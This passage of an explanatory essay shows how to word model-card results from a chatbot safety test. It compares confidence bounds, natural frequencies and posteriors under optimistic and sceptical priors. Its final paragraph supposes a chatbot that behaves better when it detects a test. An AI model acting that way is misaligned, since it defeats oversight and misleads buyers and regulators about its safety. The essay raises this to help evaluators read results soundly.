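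A buyer can see here what the developer tested and what it left out. The last sentence also rules out repeating a test until the system passes. The main weakness is the phrase "95% upper bound", which many readers will take to mean a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%.

To give an actual probability, the developer has to add a prior:

> Before the test, we thought the chatbot's rate of complying with harmful requests was equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. After it refused all 300 harmful requests in the test, we put the probability that the rate was 1 in 100 at 6%.

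Natural frequencies make this calculation easy to check. In a group of 1,000 chatbots, half with each rate, about 25 of the 500 with the higher rate would refuse all 300 requests, and so would about 370 of the 500 with the lower rate. Of these 395 chatbots, 25 (6%) have the higher rate.

A sceptic can use a different prior. If 900 of the 1,000 chatbots have the higher rate, about 44 of them would have a clean record, along with 74 of the other 100. The probability that a chatbot with a clean record has the higher rate is then 44 out of 118, or 37%.

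A flat prior does not avoid this choice. Someone who begins by treating every compliance rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely should, after 300 refusals, be about 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, so the common misreading happens to be right for that person. The refusals have this effect because they quickly rule out very high rates, where the flat prior puts most of its probability. This makes the prior less pessimistic than it looks, even though it starts with only a 1% chance that the rate is below 1%. The same test is much less reassuring for the sceptic, who worries about a rate of exactly 1%.

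| Version | Misreading it prevents | Misreading it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | A clean record means that the chatbot never fails | This chatbot has a 5% chance of having the higher failure rate |
| Bound with conditions | The result covers other languages, repeated attempts and later versions | The failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 1% |
| Posterior with a stated prior | The confidence level is the probability of safety | Everyone should reach the same probability from the same test |

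A model card has room for more than one version. It would make sense to give the bound and its conditions first, because every reader needs them, and then the probability under an optimistic prior and under a sceptical one. The experiments suggest that expressing these probabilities as counts would make them easier to follow, but these exact wordings are untested. A developer could test them cheaply by showing each version to a few dozen buyers and asking what they think the 95% means.

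### What a better format cannot fix

Presenting a result in natural frequencies requires a base rate, which is often unknown for AI systems. Nobody has counted how many of 1,000 chatbots comply with 1% of harmful requests, for example. Readers can easily mistake a sentence about 1,000 imaginary chatbots for a real count, so the writer has to label the numbers as assumptions. Showing the result for two or three base rates is safer than picking one.

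A posterior has the same weakness, because a company can choose a prior that gives the answer it wants. A regulator could prevent this by setting the prior itself, or by asking how sceptical a reader would have to be before the conclusion changed. In the chatbot example, the posterior probability of the higher rate exceeds 50% only if the reader starts out more than about 94% sure of it.

If the chatbot behaves better when it detects a test, all three versions of the sentence will be wrong, though easy to understand. A clearer version may even do more harm, because readers who understand a number have less reason to ask where it came from.
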